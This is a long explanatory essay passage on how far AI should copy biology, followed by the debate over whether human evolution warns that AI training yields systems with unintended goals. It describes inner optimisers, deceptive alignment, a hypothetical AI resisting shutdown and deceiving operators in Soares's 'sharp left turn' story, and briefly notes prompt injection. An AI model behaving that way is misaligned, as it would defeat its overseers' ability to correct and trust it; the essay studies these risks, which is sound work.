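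Sutton's rule is narrower than people often think. It bars designers from building in the contents of a mind, such as a programmer's theory of space or of how chess players think. It allows them to build in a method of learning, wherever the idea came from. Convolution and Sutton's own temporal-difference learning are both allowed, although they came from research on animals. A brain-like system that learns at several speeds would also be acceptable. A robot beaver's dam-building instincts would be acceptable if a computer search had found them, but not if a programmer had written them by hand.

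Human knowledge played a larger part in these successes than Sutton's essay suggests. Deep Blue evaluated positions using thousands of hand-built features, some of them tuned with a grandmaster's help. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the essay within a week, arguing that convolution also encodes human knowledge, because a person decided that an object should look the same wherever it appears. The essay's four examples are better evidence for the direction of progress than for Sutton's statement that computing is "the only thing that matters in the long run".

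### What aircraft took from birds

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig compare AI with aviation in their standard textbook. In their account, people succeeded in flying once they stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics.

Early aircraft designers learned from birds but dropped feathers and flapping. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, measured the lift of curved wings like a stork's and published the results in an 1889 book on bird flight as the basis of aviation. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting their wing tips, and the Wright brothers controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings. Later aircraft used hinged flaps instead. An aeroplane gets lift from fixed wings and thrust from an engine, while a bird's wings provide both.

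The equation for lift explains why this worked:

lift = ½ × ρ × v² × S × C

Here ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. A nine-kilogram albatross with 0.6 square metres of wing, gliding at 15 metres per second, needs a C of about 1.1 to stay up. A light aircraft weighs over a hundred times as much but has only about 27 times the wing area. At 60 metres per second it needs a C of 0.3, because lift increases with the square of the speed. Both stay up because their wings push air downwards, so measurements of a curved wing apply to either. Feathers affect lift only through C, and an engineer can get a suitable C from wood and cloth.

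Orville Wright recalled in 1941 that he and his brother had watched birds in the hope of learning from them, but he could not think of anything they had first learned that way. They had worked out a principle and then noticed birds using it. He compared this to watching a magician after learning the trick.

One weakness of the comparison with flight is that nobody has an equation for intelligence equivalent to the lift equation. Without one, a researcher cannot tell in advance whether a feature of the brain is essential, like the curve of a wing, or incidental, like the feathers.

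### Backpropagation and the brain

Engineers adopted backpropagation even though it seemed unlike anything a brain could do. Backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributes to the error, so that gradient descent can change the weights.

Take a network with one input, equal to 1, and two connections in a row. The first has weight a = 0.5 and the second has weight b = 2. Leaving out the nonlinear step, the middle unit has the value 0.5 and the output is 1. If the right answer is 2, the squared error is (1 − 2)² = 1. Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes with each weight:

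for b: 2 × (1 − 2) × 0.5 = −1

for a: 2 × (1 − 2) × b × 1 = −4

Both rates are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. With a step size of 0.1, b becomes 2.1 and a becomes 0.9. The output rises to 1.89 and the error drops to about 0.01.

Backpropagation adjusts each connection in a network using the strengths of connections further along. In the brain, these connections would be synapses on different neurons, and no known mechanism transmits the strength of one synapse back to an earlier one. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, raised this objection in *Nature* in 1989. Backpropagation seemed to need error signals that travel backwards along nerve fibres, which carry their pulses forwards. A second set of fibres could carry the errors instead, but its connections would have to match the strengths of the forward ones.

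Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the weights used to send errors back need not exactly match the forward weights. They sent errors back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights gradually adjusted until the errors became useful. But methods of this kind did poorly on large sets of photographs.

*Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), by Lillicrap, Santoro, Hinton and colleagues, gave a fuller reply to Crick. The cortex has plenty of feedback connections, but they seem to change the activity of the neurons they reach instead of delivering a separate error signal. The paper suggested that this change could itself carry the error information. If a neuron's activity is 0.5 and feedback from later areas pushes it to 0.6, its incoming synapses could strengthen until the neuron reaches 0.6 without the feedback. Each synapse would need only information available at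 its own neuron, yet the network as a whole would roughly follow the gradient.

*New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation* (Yuan, 2020) reports an evolutionary argument that following the gradient works so well in deep networks that evolution would probably have favoured brains that come close to it. This makes the idea plausible, but there is still little direct evidence that synapses in the cortex change in this way. If the idea is right, brains and artificial networks both follow a gradient by different means, much as birds and aeroplanes both produce lift. Engineers could use backpropagation without settling the question because it already worked.

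### "Attention" as a matrix operation

The vocabulary of AI can make a design look more biological than it is. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced in 2017. Despite its psychological name, attention in a transformer is only a few steps of arithmetic:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network multiplies the numbers representing each word by three learned matrices to get a "query", a "key" and a "value", which form the rows of Q, K and V. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how relevant one word is to another, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If two words have scores of 2 and 0 for a given query, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If their values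 are 10 and 20, the result is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 20 = 11.2.

Vaswani and his colleagues had an engineering reason for relying on attention. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words of its training text at once, which suits modern chips.

Like a transformer, an animal gives some inputs priority over others, but *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026) calls the resemblance misleading. A hungry animal and a frightened one notice different things in the same scene because their internal states change what matters to them. A transformer has no separate state of this kind, and its matrices stay fixed after training. A goal written in the prompt affects how much weight the network gives to other words, but the network receives the goal as more text. This may be one reason an instruction hidden in a web page can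 distract a language model from its task.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its simpler successor

Without a theory to tell essential biological features from incidental ones, researchers can still remove a feature from a working system and see what happens. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is an unusually good test case because several groups have done this with it.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the fast module runs twice before each run of the slow planning module. An outer loop feeds the result back in up to 16 times so the model can improve its answer. Training uses a shortcut that sends errors back through only the last step of each module. Full backpropagation would need a record of every step, which Wang and colleagues think a brain is unlikely to keep.

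They reported that the model solved 40.3% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training on about 1,000 examples. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, scored 34.5%. The model also found the best route through 74.5% of a set of hard mazes and solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus. The abstract describes the model's Sudoku performance as nearly perfect with only 1,000 training samples, but the model reached that accuracy in experiments with 3.8 million puzzles.

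ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives a score of 32% on hidden puzzles, which is lower than the published figure. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the model scored 2%. The ARC Prize team then changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with one transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
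| Allow one round of revision instead of none | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Doubles |
| Train only on the examples from the test puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Use 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Falls by about 4 points |

The transformer came this close without tuning and with less computing. The model also identifies each puzzle by a code it learns in training, so it cannot attempt a puzzle it has not trained on. ARC Prize concluded that most of the model's performance comes from training on the worked examples of the test puzzles themselves.

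Wang and colleagues had also cited biology for the outer loop, the part that mattered most, pointing to the brain's feedback connections and to rhythms that may control when the brain learns. But the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design, already had a similar loop without a biological rationale.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) removed the biology. Its Tiny Recursive Model uses a single two-layer network that alternates between updating working notes and updating a proposed answer. The paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

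| Test | Hierarchical Reasoning Model (27 million weights) | Tiny Recursive Model (5–7 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Very hard Sudokus | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Hard mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |

The largest gain on Sudoku came from dropping the training shortcut that Wang and colleagues had defended as closer to the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau's model solved 56.5% of the puzzles with the shortcut and 87.4% when she sent errors back through all seven steps of the last cycle. Using two separate networks instead of one reduced the score to 82.4%.

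Some of the small model's success comes from ordinary engineering. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) attribute a substantial part of its ARC score to solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. The Sudoku version, which has no attention, failed on every maze. Much larger systems were already ahead on ARC-AGI-1, including one built on the language model Grok 4 that scored 79.6%. The best language models have since come close to solving the whole set.

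Wang and colleagues also argued that their trained model resembles the mouse brain. In mice, activity in higher areas of the cortex varies in 2.25 times as many independent ways as activity in sensory areas. In the model, the slow module varied in about three times as many independent ways as the fast one after training, though the two were almost equal before it. They acknowledged that this evidence was only correlational. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's simpler account, the slow module holds the current answer and the fast one holds the working. The slow module might then vary in many ways because answers differ from puzzle to puzzle, even if it has no deeper similarity to a cortex.

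Even the division between planner and worker depends on the task. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that the slow module holds the developing solution in Sudoku, while the fast module holds most of the developing route in mazes. They also found that a standard transformer run in a loop solved slightly more Sudokus than the brain-inspired model.

Combining fast and slow processes may still be useful. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) replaced the notes and the answer with a single set of numbers that change at different speeds, and took the answer only from the slower half. This beat the Tiny Recursive Model by 3.8 points on Sudoku and its published ARC-AGI-1 score by 5.4. They think the slow numbers help by making it harder for the network to memorise its training puzzles. A plain version with one set of numbers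 solved over 99% of those puzzles but less than 60% of new ones. The idea taken from biology was therefore partly right, though perhaps for a reason unrelated to planning.

### Sharing computations and learning from experience

Page, who works at the University of Missouri–Kansas City and the company Predaptic, takes a middle position. He thinks machines should share the computations that let organisms adapt, but that much of the brain's anatomy is an accident of its history. An amoeba finds food and avoids harm without any neurons.

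Page lists six computations that he believes every adaptive system needs. The system must match its effort to the situation, pick out what matters, judge whether something is good or bad for it, keep track of where it is, distinguish itself from its surroundings, and adjust to experience. He links common AI failures to missing items on this list. For example, a language model that obeys an instruction planted in a document has failed to separate its own instructions from outside material. He says a machine needs these computations only if it has something at stake. An animal does, because it dies if it can't keep itself warm, but a thermostat still works after failing to keep a room warm.

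This resembles the lesson from flight, with the six computations in place of aerodynamics. But aerodynamics gives exact predictions, while Page's list so far only sorts known problems. He grants that each failure already has an ordinary engineering explanation and that other lists are possible. A machine that had all six computations and avoided the failures would be much stronger evidence.

Sutton also thinks AI should learn from experience, as animals do. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, which prompted Karpathy's comparison of animals with ghosts, he objected that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. An animal acts, sees the result and changes its expectations throughout its life. Sutton argued that a language model in use receives no such correction, and that predicting the next word is not a real goal because it changes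 nothing outside the model. He thought that understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

Many people see language models as the best confirmation of "The Bitter Lesson" because they improve reliably with more computing power. Sutton was less sure, because the models also depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to surpass them, as AlphaGo Zero surpassed the earlier program that had started from human games.

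Reinforcement learning partly answers his objection, because it lets a language model learn from the results of its own actions. But this training usually happens before release, on tasks that developers have chosen, and it builds on pretraining. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Most tasks that people give language models have neither. No system that learned from experience alone has yet matched the range of tasks that language models can do.

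## The case that evolution warns about AI training

Developers choose the score that training improves, whether an AI system learns from human text or from the results of its own actions. Some researchers think human evolution shows how this can go wrong. Natural selection favoured traits that spread genes, yet it produced people who want sweet food, sex and status, and who use contraception. If AI training is similar enough, a company could reward a system for one thing and get a capable system that pursues another.

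Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the biological half of this argument in a series of essays in 2007. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, return to it in chapter four, "You Don't Get What You Train For", of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's main claim is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. The comparison with evolution supports one step towards that claim, which is that developers cannot rely on gradient descent to give an AI the goals they intend. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a critical essay, calls the comparison the book's primary argument for that step.

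### Fitness and human desires

A gene becomes more common when its effects help copies of it reach the next generation, including copies that relatives carry. Inclusive genetic fitness counts the effects on copies in both the animal and its relatives. In Yudkowsky's *An Alien God*, a gene makes an animal give up one unit of resources so that its brother gains three. The brother has a one-in-two chance of sharing the gene, so the average benefit to copies of the gene is ½ × 3 = 1.5 units, more than the one unit given up. The gene can therefore spread even though it harms the animal that carries it. Similar reasoning may explain why worker ants raise their mother's offspring instead of having their own. Rubin's *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024) includes species with such non-breeding members among its puzzles.

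John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An animal has traits that helped its ancestors reproduce, and it keeps using them whether or not they still help. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, gives the example of the human taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago, this taste led people to scarce calories. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries, and ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything people ate then, but the taste has stayed the same. Someone who follows it may put on weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children. Overeating became a problem too recently for natural selection to have weakened the taste much.

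Yudkowsky separates the cause of a taste bud from its contents. The cause is a long history in which people who liked sugar had more descendants. The taste bud is a chemical sensor linked to brain circuits that make a person want more of the same food, and nothing in it represents descendants. He compares it to a screwdriver, which does not change shape to fit a different screw even though someone designed it to turn screws.

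For contrast with humans, Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines creatures who care only about inclusive genetic fitness. They would never have sex with birth control, and they would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets reduced their chances of reproducing. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net burden, then kill herself.

MIRI's *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, answers the obvious objection that many people want children by arguing that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. People compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate to sperm or egg banks, and the banks have to pay their donors. Most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling.

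These examples show that people do not maximise their number of descendants, but they do not show that human desires no longer promote reproduction. There are over eight billion people, and most adults still become parents. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* calls humans "weirdly aligned" with natural selection, a term it uses broadly to cover whatever tends to go on existing. The most secure version of the biological claim is that fitness shaped human desires but is not what people are trying to achieve.

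### The argument step by step

With the biology and the claims about AI kept apart, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Biology:** Natural selection makes genes more common when they raise inclusive genetic fitness.
2. **Biology:** It produced humans, who can reason and plan, but who mostly want things such as food, sex, status and company.
3. **Biology:** Satisfying these desires usually raised fitness in the conditions in which humans evolved, and often fails to do so today.
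4. **AI training:** Gradient descent changes a network according to how its outputs score, whatever goal, if any, lies behind them.
5. **AI training:** A sufficiently capable network may come to pursue a goal of its own.
6. **AI training:** That goal may earn high scores in training and lead to something quite different in new conditions.

If all six are true, a good score in training does not show that a system has the goal its developers had in mind.

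Biologists would add qualifications to the first three, since chance also affects which genes spread, but few would reject them. The fourth describes how training works. The argument therefore depends on whether capable networks acquire goals and whether those goals differ from what the training score rewards. By the mechanism test, evolution is evidence for this only if AI training shares whatever caused the mismatch in humans. Proponents say the mismatch arose because natural selection acted on results and never on the desires behind them, and that gradient descent has the same limitation. Critics reply that this description is too broad.

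Evolution is not an agent and never wanted anything from humans, so it may seem odd to speak of a mismatch. Soares accepts this in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* but is not reassured by it. He writes that even if evolution could complain about contraception, people would not particularly care, and an AI with goals of its own might treat human complaints the same way.

### Inner optimisers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues put the argument in machine learning terms. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights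 to improve a measure called the base objective.

Training may sometimes produce a network that itself searches through plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, or inner optimiser, and it chooses plans according to its own objective. Programmers write the base objective used in training, but they cannot directly write the inner one. In these terms, inclusive genetic fitness is the base objective of natural selection, and human brains are inner optimisers. Most plants are not, because they respond to their surroundings in fixed ways that natural selection has tuned.

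Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the risk with an agent that learns to get through mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. Training could produce an agent whose objective is to reach doors or one whose objective is to reach red things. Suppose each agent always reaches its target, and the developers then test both in 100 new mazes with blue doors and a red object somewhere else.

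| | Reward of the agent that seeks doors | Reward of the agent that seeks red things |
|---|---|---|
| 100 training mazes, red doors | 100 | 100 |
| 100 new mazes, blue doors and a red object | 100 | 0 |

Both agents earn every available reward in training, so the score does not lead gradient descent to change either of them. In the new mazes, the second agent still navigates well but goes to the wrong place, which means its ability has carried over without the intended goal.

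A developer could fix this by adding doors of other colours to the training mazes. The paper also gives an example that is harder to fix. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, so the environment contains the information needed to tell the two objectives apart. But training scores only behaviour, which is the same for both agents.

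Hubinger and colleagues also explain that an inner optimiser might end up with a substitute for the base objective because a substitute can be much easier to use. Children avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to work out that an injured toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A cleaning robot might similarly end up with the objective of collecting dust in its vacuum cleaner. It would clean floors well in training, but would later empty a potted plant when it found that soil was a quicker source of dirt.

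One part of this explanation fits evolution better than AI. Early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw or heard, so a desire to spread their genes would have required an inborn idea of what genes are. Hubinger and colleagues note that machine learning seems to differ, since a system's training data may reveal a good deal about its objective. Language models are an extreme case, because their training text is full of descriptions of what people want. That should make it easier for them to represent the intended goal, though they can represent it without pursuing it.

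### Why training might produce an inner optimiser

A network could do well without any internal search, by storing a good response to each kind of situation. Hubinger and colleagues think this becomes harder as situations become more varied, and they offer a simple model of the trade-off. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different response. Training can supply a total of P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of candidate responses. Giving the network an internal search worth x bits uses up f(x) of that total. The optimisation available in each situation is then

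(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Training must divide its stored responses among all N situations, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever one it faces. For illustration, suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x².

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best amount of internal search (x) | Total per situation without search | Total per situation with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 |
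| 20 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Search hardly helps with two kinds of situation, but it doubles the total with twenty. This fits the difference between plants and people, and suggests that general-purpose AI systems are more likely than narrow ones to become inner optimisers. But Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and nobody has measured f(x) for a real network.

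They also give a reason to expect this result less often in AI. A genome cannot specify every synapse, so evolution has to use compact designs, and a general method of search is more compact than a long list of responses. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it does not have this constraint, although other features of training may favour simple solutions. The fact that evolution produced inner optimisers is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

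In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues believed that no existing system was a dangerous inner optimiser and said it was unknown whether future ones would be. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether trained systems acquire unintended goals. The 2019 team worried most about "deceptive alignment", in which a system understands the base objective but pursues it only as a means to some other end, so it behaves well in training and perhaps not afterwards. Human evolution contains no precedent for this, because our ancestors did not know about natural selection and so could not have pretended to pursue genetic fitness.

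### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that a mismatch would appear suddenly, in a "sharp left turn" when an AI's abilities spread quickly to many fields but its trained good behaviour does not. He calls human evolution the "central analogy". Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not reason about genetic fitness. Their descendants can, but they did not start eating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms.

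Human abilities, however, spread far beyond anything natural selection had acted on. People reached the Moon even though their ancestors were never selected for skill at building rockets. Their aircraft fly faster and higher than any bird and carry far heavier loads. Soares adds that humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains, so an AI might not need to improve itself to make a similar jump.

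Yudkowsky had made a related point about timing in "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons for pessimism published shortly before Soares's essay. In a passage that *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes and criticises, he describes humans rising over about 50,000 years, which is very fast by the standards of natural selection. Farming began about 40,000 years into that period, but human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness only later, with more advanced technology. On this account, checking whether early farmers were still having plenty of children would have revealed no problem.

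Soares also gives a reason, independent of human history, why abilities should spread further than goals. A system can learn the same rules of accurate thinking from many different tasks, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for apples and for coins. He pictures good thinking as a well that systems slide into from many starting points. A system's goal is a "free parameter" because accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal and does not steer the system towards the one its developers chose. Accurate thinking may even work against their training, since a system that has learned to accept being switched off may later work out that staying on serves its goal.

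He illustrates this with a fictional company called OpenMind. Its researchers use many games and simulations to train an AI to follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove it from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and they decide that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, is easy. Then the system's abilities grow rapidly. Its training against wishful thinking carries over to new situations, because a planner with any goal needs accurate beliefs, but its willingness to be shut down does not carry over. It begins to deceive its operators when that is useful.

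This makes the prediction hard to test in advance. Soares says that a model's success at answering moral questions is little evidence either way. He points out that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this does not make a more intelligent chimpanzee more likely to give up hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes. He admits that his view has an "inconvenient property", which is that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. A better scientific understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he does not say which levels. Language models have gained many abilities since 2022, but without a stated threshold it is hard to say how far this counts against his view.

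Others dispute the evolutionary part of the argument. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that human abilities jumped for reasons specific to evolution.

### What a single case can support

Proponents differ over how much they claim the comparison proves. Hubinger and colleagues, the most cautious, call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" in a footnote and say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. As an existence proof, the human case shows that a process which selects for one thing can produce a capable mind that wants another, but a single example does not show how often this happens.

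Researchers can also use the comparison to form hypotheses about AI. Human desires track things that are easy to sense, such as sweetness and pain, and they stopped matching what improves fitness when technology changed the environment. Researchers can look for the same pattern in trained networks by changing the test conditions, as in the mazes with blue doors. The results are evidence about AI regardless of how closely training resembles evolution.

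Soares and Yudkowsky go further and make a forecast. Soares writes that good behaviour will "predictably" fail to keep up with ability. In their book's central sentence, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, they write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Yet Soares calls human evolution "the one real example of intelligence being developed we have to look at". In *The Standard Analogy*, an invented debate between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist calls it "our only example". dynomight also points out, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, that the usual version of the argument rests on a single attempt.

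One case cannot support a confident forecast by itself. Laplace's rule estimates the chance that something will happen again as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where it has happened s times in n trials, assuming that every underlying rate was equally likely to begin with. One mismatch in one trial gives a chance of 2/3, which is worrying but far from certain, and even that estimate depends on counting AI training as another trial of the same kind as human evolution. The confidence that Soares and Yudkowsky express must therefore come mainly from their claim that accurate thinking serves almost any goal. That claim could be true even if the comparison with evolution were a poor one.

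Soares also concedes that people have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee these problems and adjust their training methods. A developer who notices an agent heading for red objects can change the mazes, whereas early humans were never tested in a world with contraception. He doubts that this advantage will be enough, because he expects systems to pass such tests until their abilities take off.

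## The case that evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training

Soares expects AI to repeat a pattern from human history, in which abilities grew too fast for natural selection to keep them tied to genetic fitness. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that human abilities grew suddenly, but he thinks the cause was a feature of evolution that AI training lacks. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (Pope, 2022) argued that people get their values from learning and that evolution affects those values only indirectly. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) His 2023 essay, which won first prize in the Worldviews contest of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, deals with sudden gains in ability.

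### Genes build a learner

Evolution changes genes, which help to build a brain that can learn and that finds certain things rewarding. The brain then acquires its values from experience. Pope calls this a two-level process. He argues that if we already knew how a particular person learns, what rewards them and where they grew up, we would learn nothing more about their values from knowing about evolution.

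Gradient descent has only one level, because it changes the same weights that produce the network's behaviour. Experience changes a brain's synapses in a similar way. Pope therefore thinks that anyone who wants to know how an AI's goals will relate to its training should look at how people come to care about things during their lives.

He adds that there is far more evidence of this kind. Humans evolved once, under conditions that researchers can only partly reconstruct, whereas billions of people are learning now and psychologists can study them. In 2022 he gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking on this question, evolution 4%, and everything else, including economics, game theory and experiments on AI, 36%. He later noted that his weights had shifted a good deal towards the experiments on AI. Nearly all people have the same basic reward circuits and grow up among other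 humans, so they are not independent cases, but they still vary in ways that a single evolutionary history cannot.

Human learning also produces a mismatch, but a milder one. Pope imagines a button that would stimulate a person's reward circuits as strongly as possible but also kill someone they love. Most people would not press it, even though reward shaped their values. They care instead about things closely related to what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up with dogs and loved them would probably not wipe out dogs after gaining enormous power. Pope admits that this depends on the person, and that many people would harm themselves if they could alter their own minds. Nobody has had enough power to test the prediction about dogs.

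Pope's best argument about values is that natural selection can favour a trait only if some individuals have more of it than others. No early human had the idea of genetic fitness, so none could care about it more than their neighbours did, and selection could not favour caring about it. On this account, evolution's failure to produce people who pursue fitness is weak evidence of how hard it is to teach a goal that the learner can understand. But some human values are hard to define, and one reader asked Pope how an AI would learn to do what is right when philosophers still disagree about what that means.

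### How much a genome can carry

Evolution had to work through a learner partly because a genome is so small, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in his 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning*. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about six billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. That has to cover the rest of the body as well as the brain. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes allows a whole byte for each letter.)

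A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. In round numbers, a brain has 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 100 trillion synapses. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so the list would need

10¹⁴ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A genome must therefore rely on compact rules, such as "connect to nearby cells of this type", and apply them over and over. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He thinks it explains how animals can be born with complex abilities without a gene for every connection, and he suggests that being forced to use short rules may have favoured circuits that work in many situations.

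Pretraining has no such bottleneck. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much as the genome. Training can in principle give a network much more detailed preferences than genes can give a brain, though they may not be the ones the developer intended.

### Separate training runs

The usual argument treats early humans as a system in training and modern humans as the same system after release. The system learned to like sugar on the savannah and was then moved to a world with supermarkets. Pope objects that no human being has gone through this change. A child born today starts with a new brain, which learns from modern surroundings, including modern food and schools. He describes early and modern humans as two separate training runs with different data. Two such runs unsurprisingly produce people who behave differently,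 and the difference does not show how one trained network will behave when its surroundings change.

This is right about brains but less so about genes. The taste for sugar is partly inborn, so modern children learn from a reward that came from the old environment. The closest equivalent in AI would be a company that wrote a scoring rule for one set of tasks and then used it to train a new model on different tasks. The company could get bad results, but for a different reason than the agent in the mazes, whose weights stayed the same while the doors changed from red to blue.

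Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts much of this description in his reply to Pope but does not find it comforting. He argues that if everything depends on the details of each training run, developers who keep training more capable systems on new data and by new methods cannot be sure that the next run will turn out like the last.

### The arithmetic of the human leap

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so its offspring inherit its genes but have to learn nearly everything else again. According to Pope, this made evolution extremely wasteful, because most of the effort went into individual learners that then died.

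He estimates the waste by assuming that a brain changes itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one person's brain makes

2 × 31.5 million × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion

changes before evolution completes a single step. Suppose that culture, through teaching, imitation and language, then passes on only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns. That leaves about 120,000 changes per generation instead of one, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the fraction. If only one millionth survived, culture would still advance about 1,200 times faster.

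The calculation depends more on the assumption that one change in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks this is conservative, since brains probably learn more efficiently than evolution does. But much of what people learn, such as how to walk or speak the local language, is the same from one person to the next and contributes nothing new. A generation of selection can also affect many genes at once across a whole population. The calculation is a good reason to think that culture is much faster than genetic change, but the figure of 100,000 is not a measurement.

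In Pope's account, early humans gradually became more intelligent as their brains grew or worked better, but this made little difference while each generation's knowledge was lost. Progress accelerated once enough knowledge survived from one generation to the next, which didn't require any individual brain to suddenly become more capable.

The timing of human progress is a problem for Pope's account. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old but began farming only about 12,000 years ago, after roughly 96% of that time had passed. A reader of Pope's essay pointed out that humans seem to have leapt ahead at least twice, first when they overtook other human species and again when large farming societies appeared. Pope's account explains the first leap better than the second. Growing populations and, later, writing could have increased the share of knowledge that survived, but in that case the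 end of the old bottleneck was only one of several causes of the leap.

### Why Pope sees no such reserve in AI

Pope argues that no sensible developer would train AI the way evolution works. A company that copied evolution would train millions of small networks separately, each for around a billion steps, then delete them all and keep only a slight change to the settings for the next batch. If the networks could leave notes for their successors, progress would jump. Developers instead put most of their computing into one large network and keep what it learns, because that gets them the most ability for their money.

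AI developers run smaller experiments before large training runs. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with between 1,000 and 10,000 times less computing. Pope doubts that all the experiments behind GPT-4 together used as much computing as the final run. He also cites Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, in which an inner learning loop runs within an outer one, as a brain's learning happens within evolution. The inner loop originally took 10 to 40 times more computing than the outer one. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner loop's work and got about the same results.

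Companies still train each new model largely from scratch, which looks like the waste that Pope attributes to evolution. His answer is that each leading model uses several times more computing than the one before. Suppose the factor is ten. All the earlier models together then used

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … ≈ 0.11

of the computing that goes into the newest one. Even if a company could reuse every bit of that earlier work, it would gain only 11%. With a factor of two, the earlier models would add up to as much as the newest one, which would double the total but still come nowhere near a factor of a billion.

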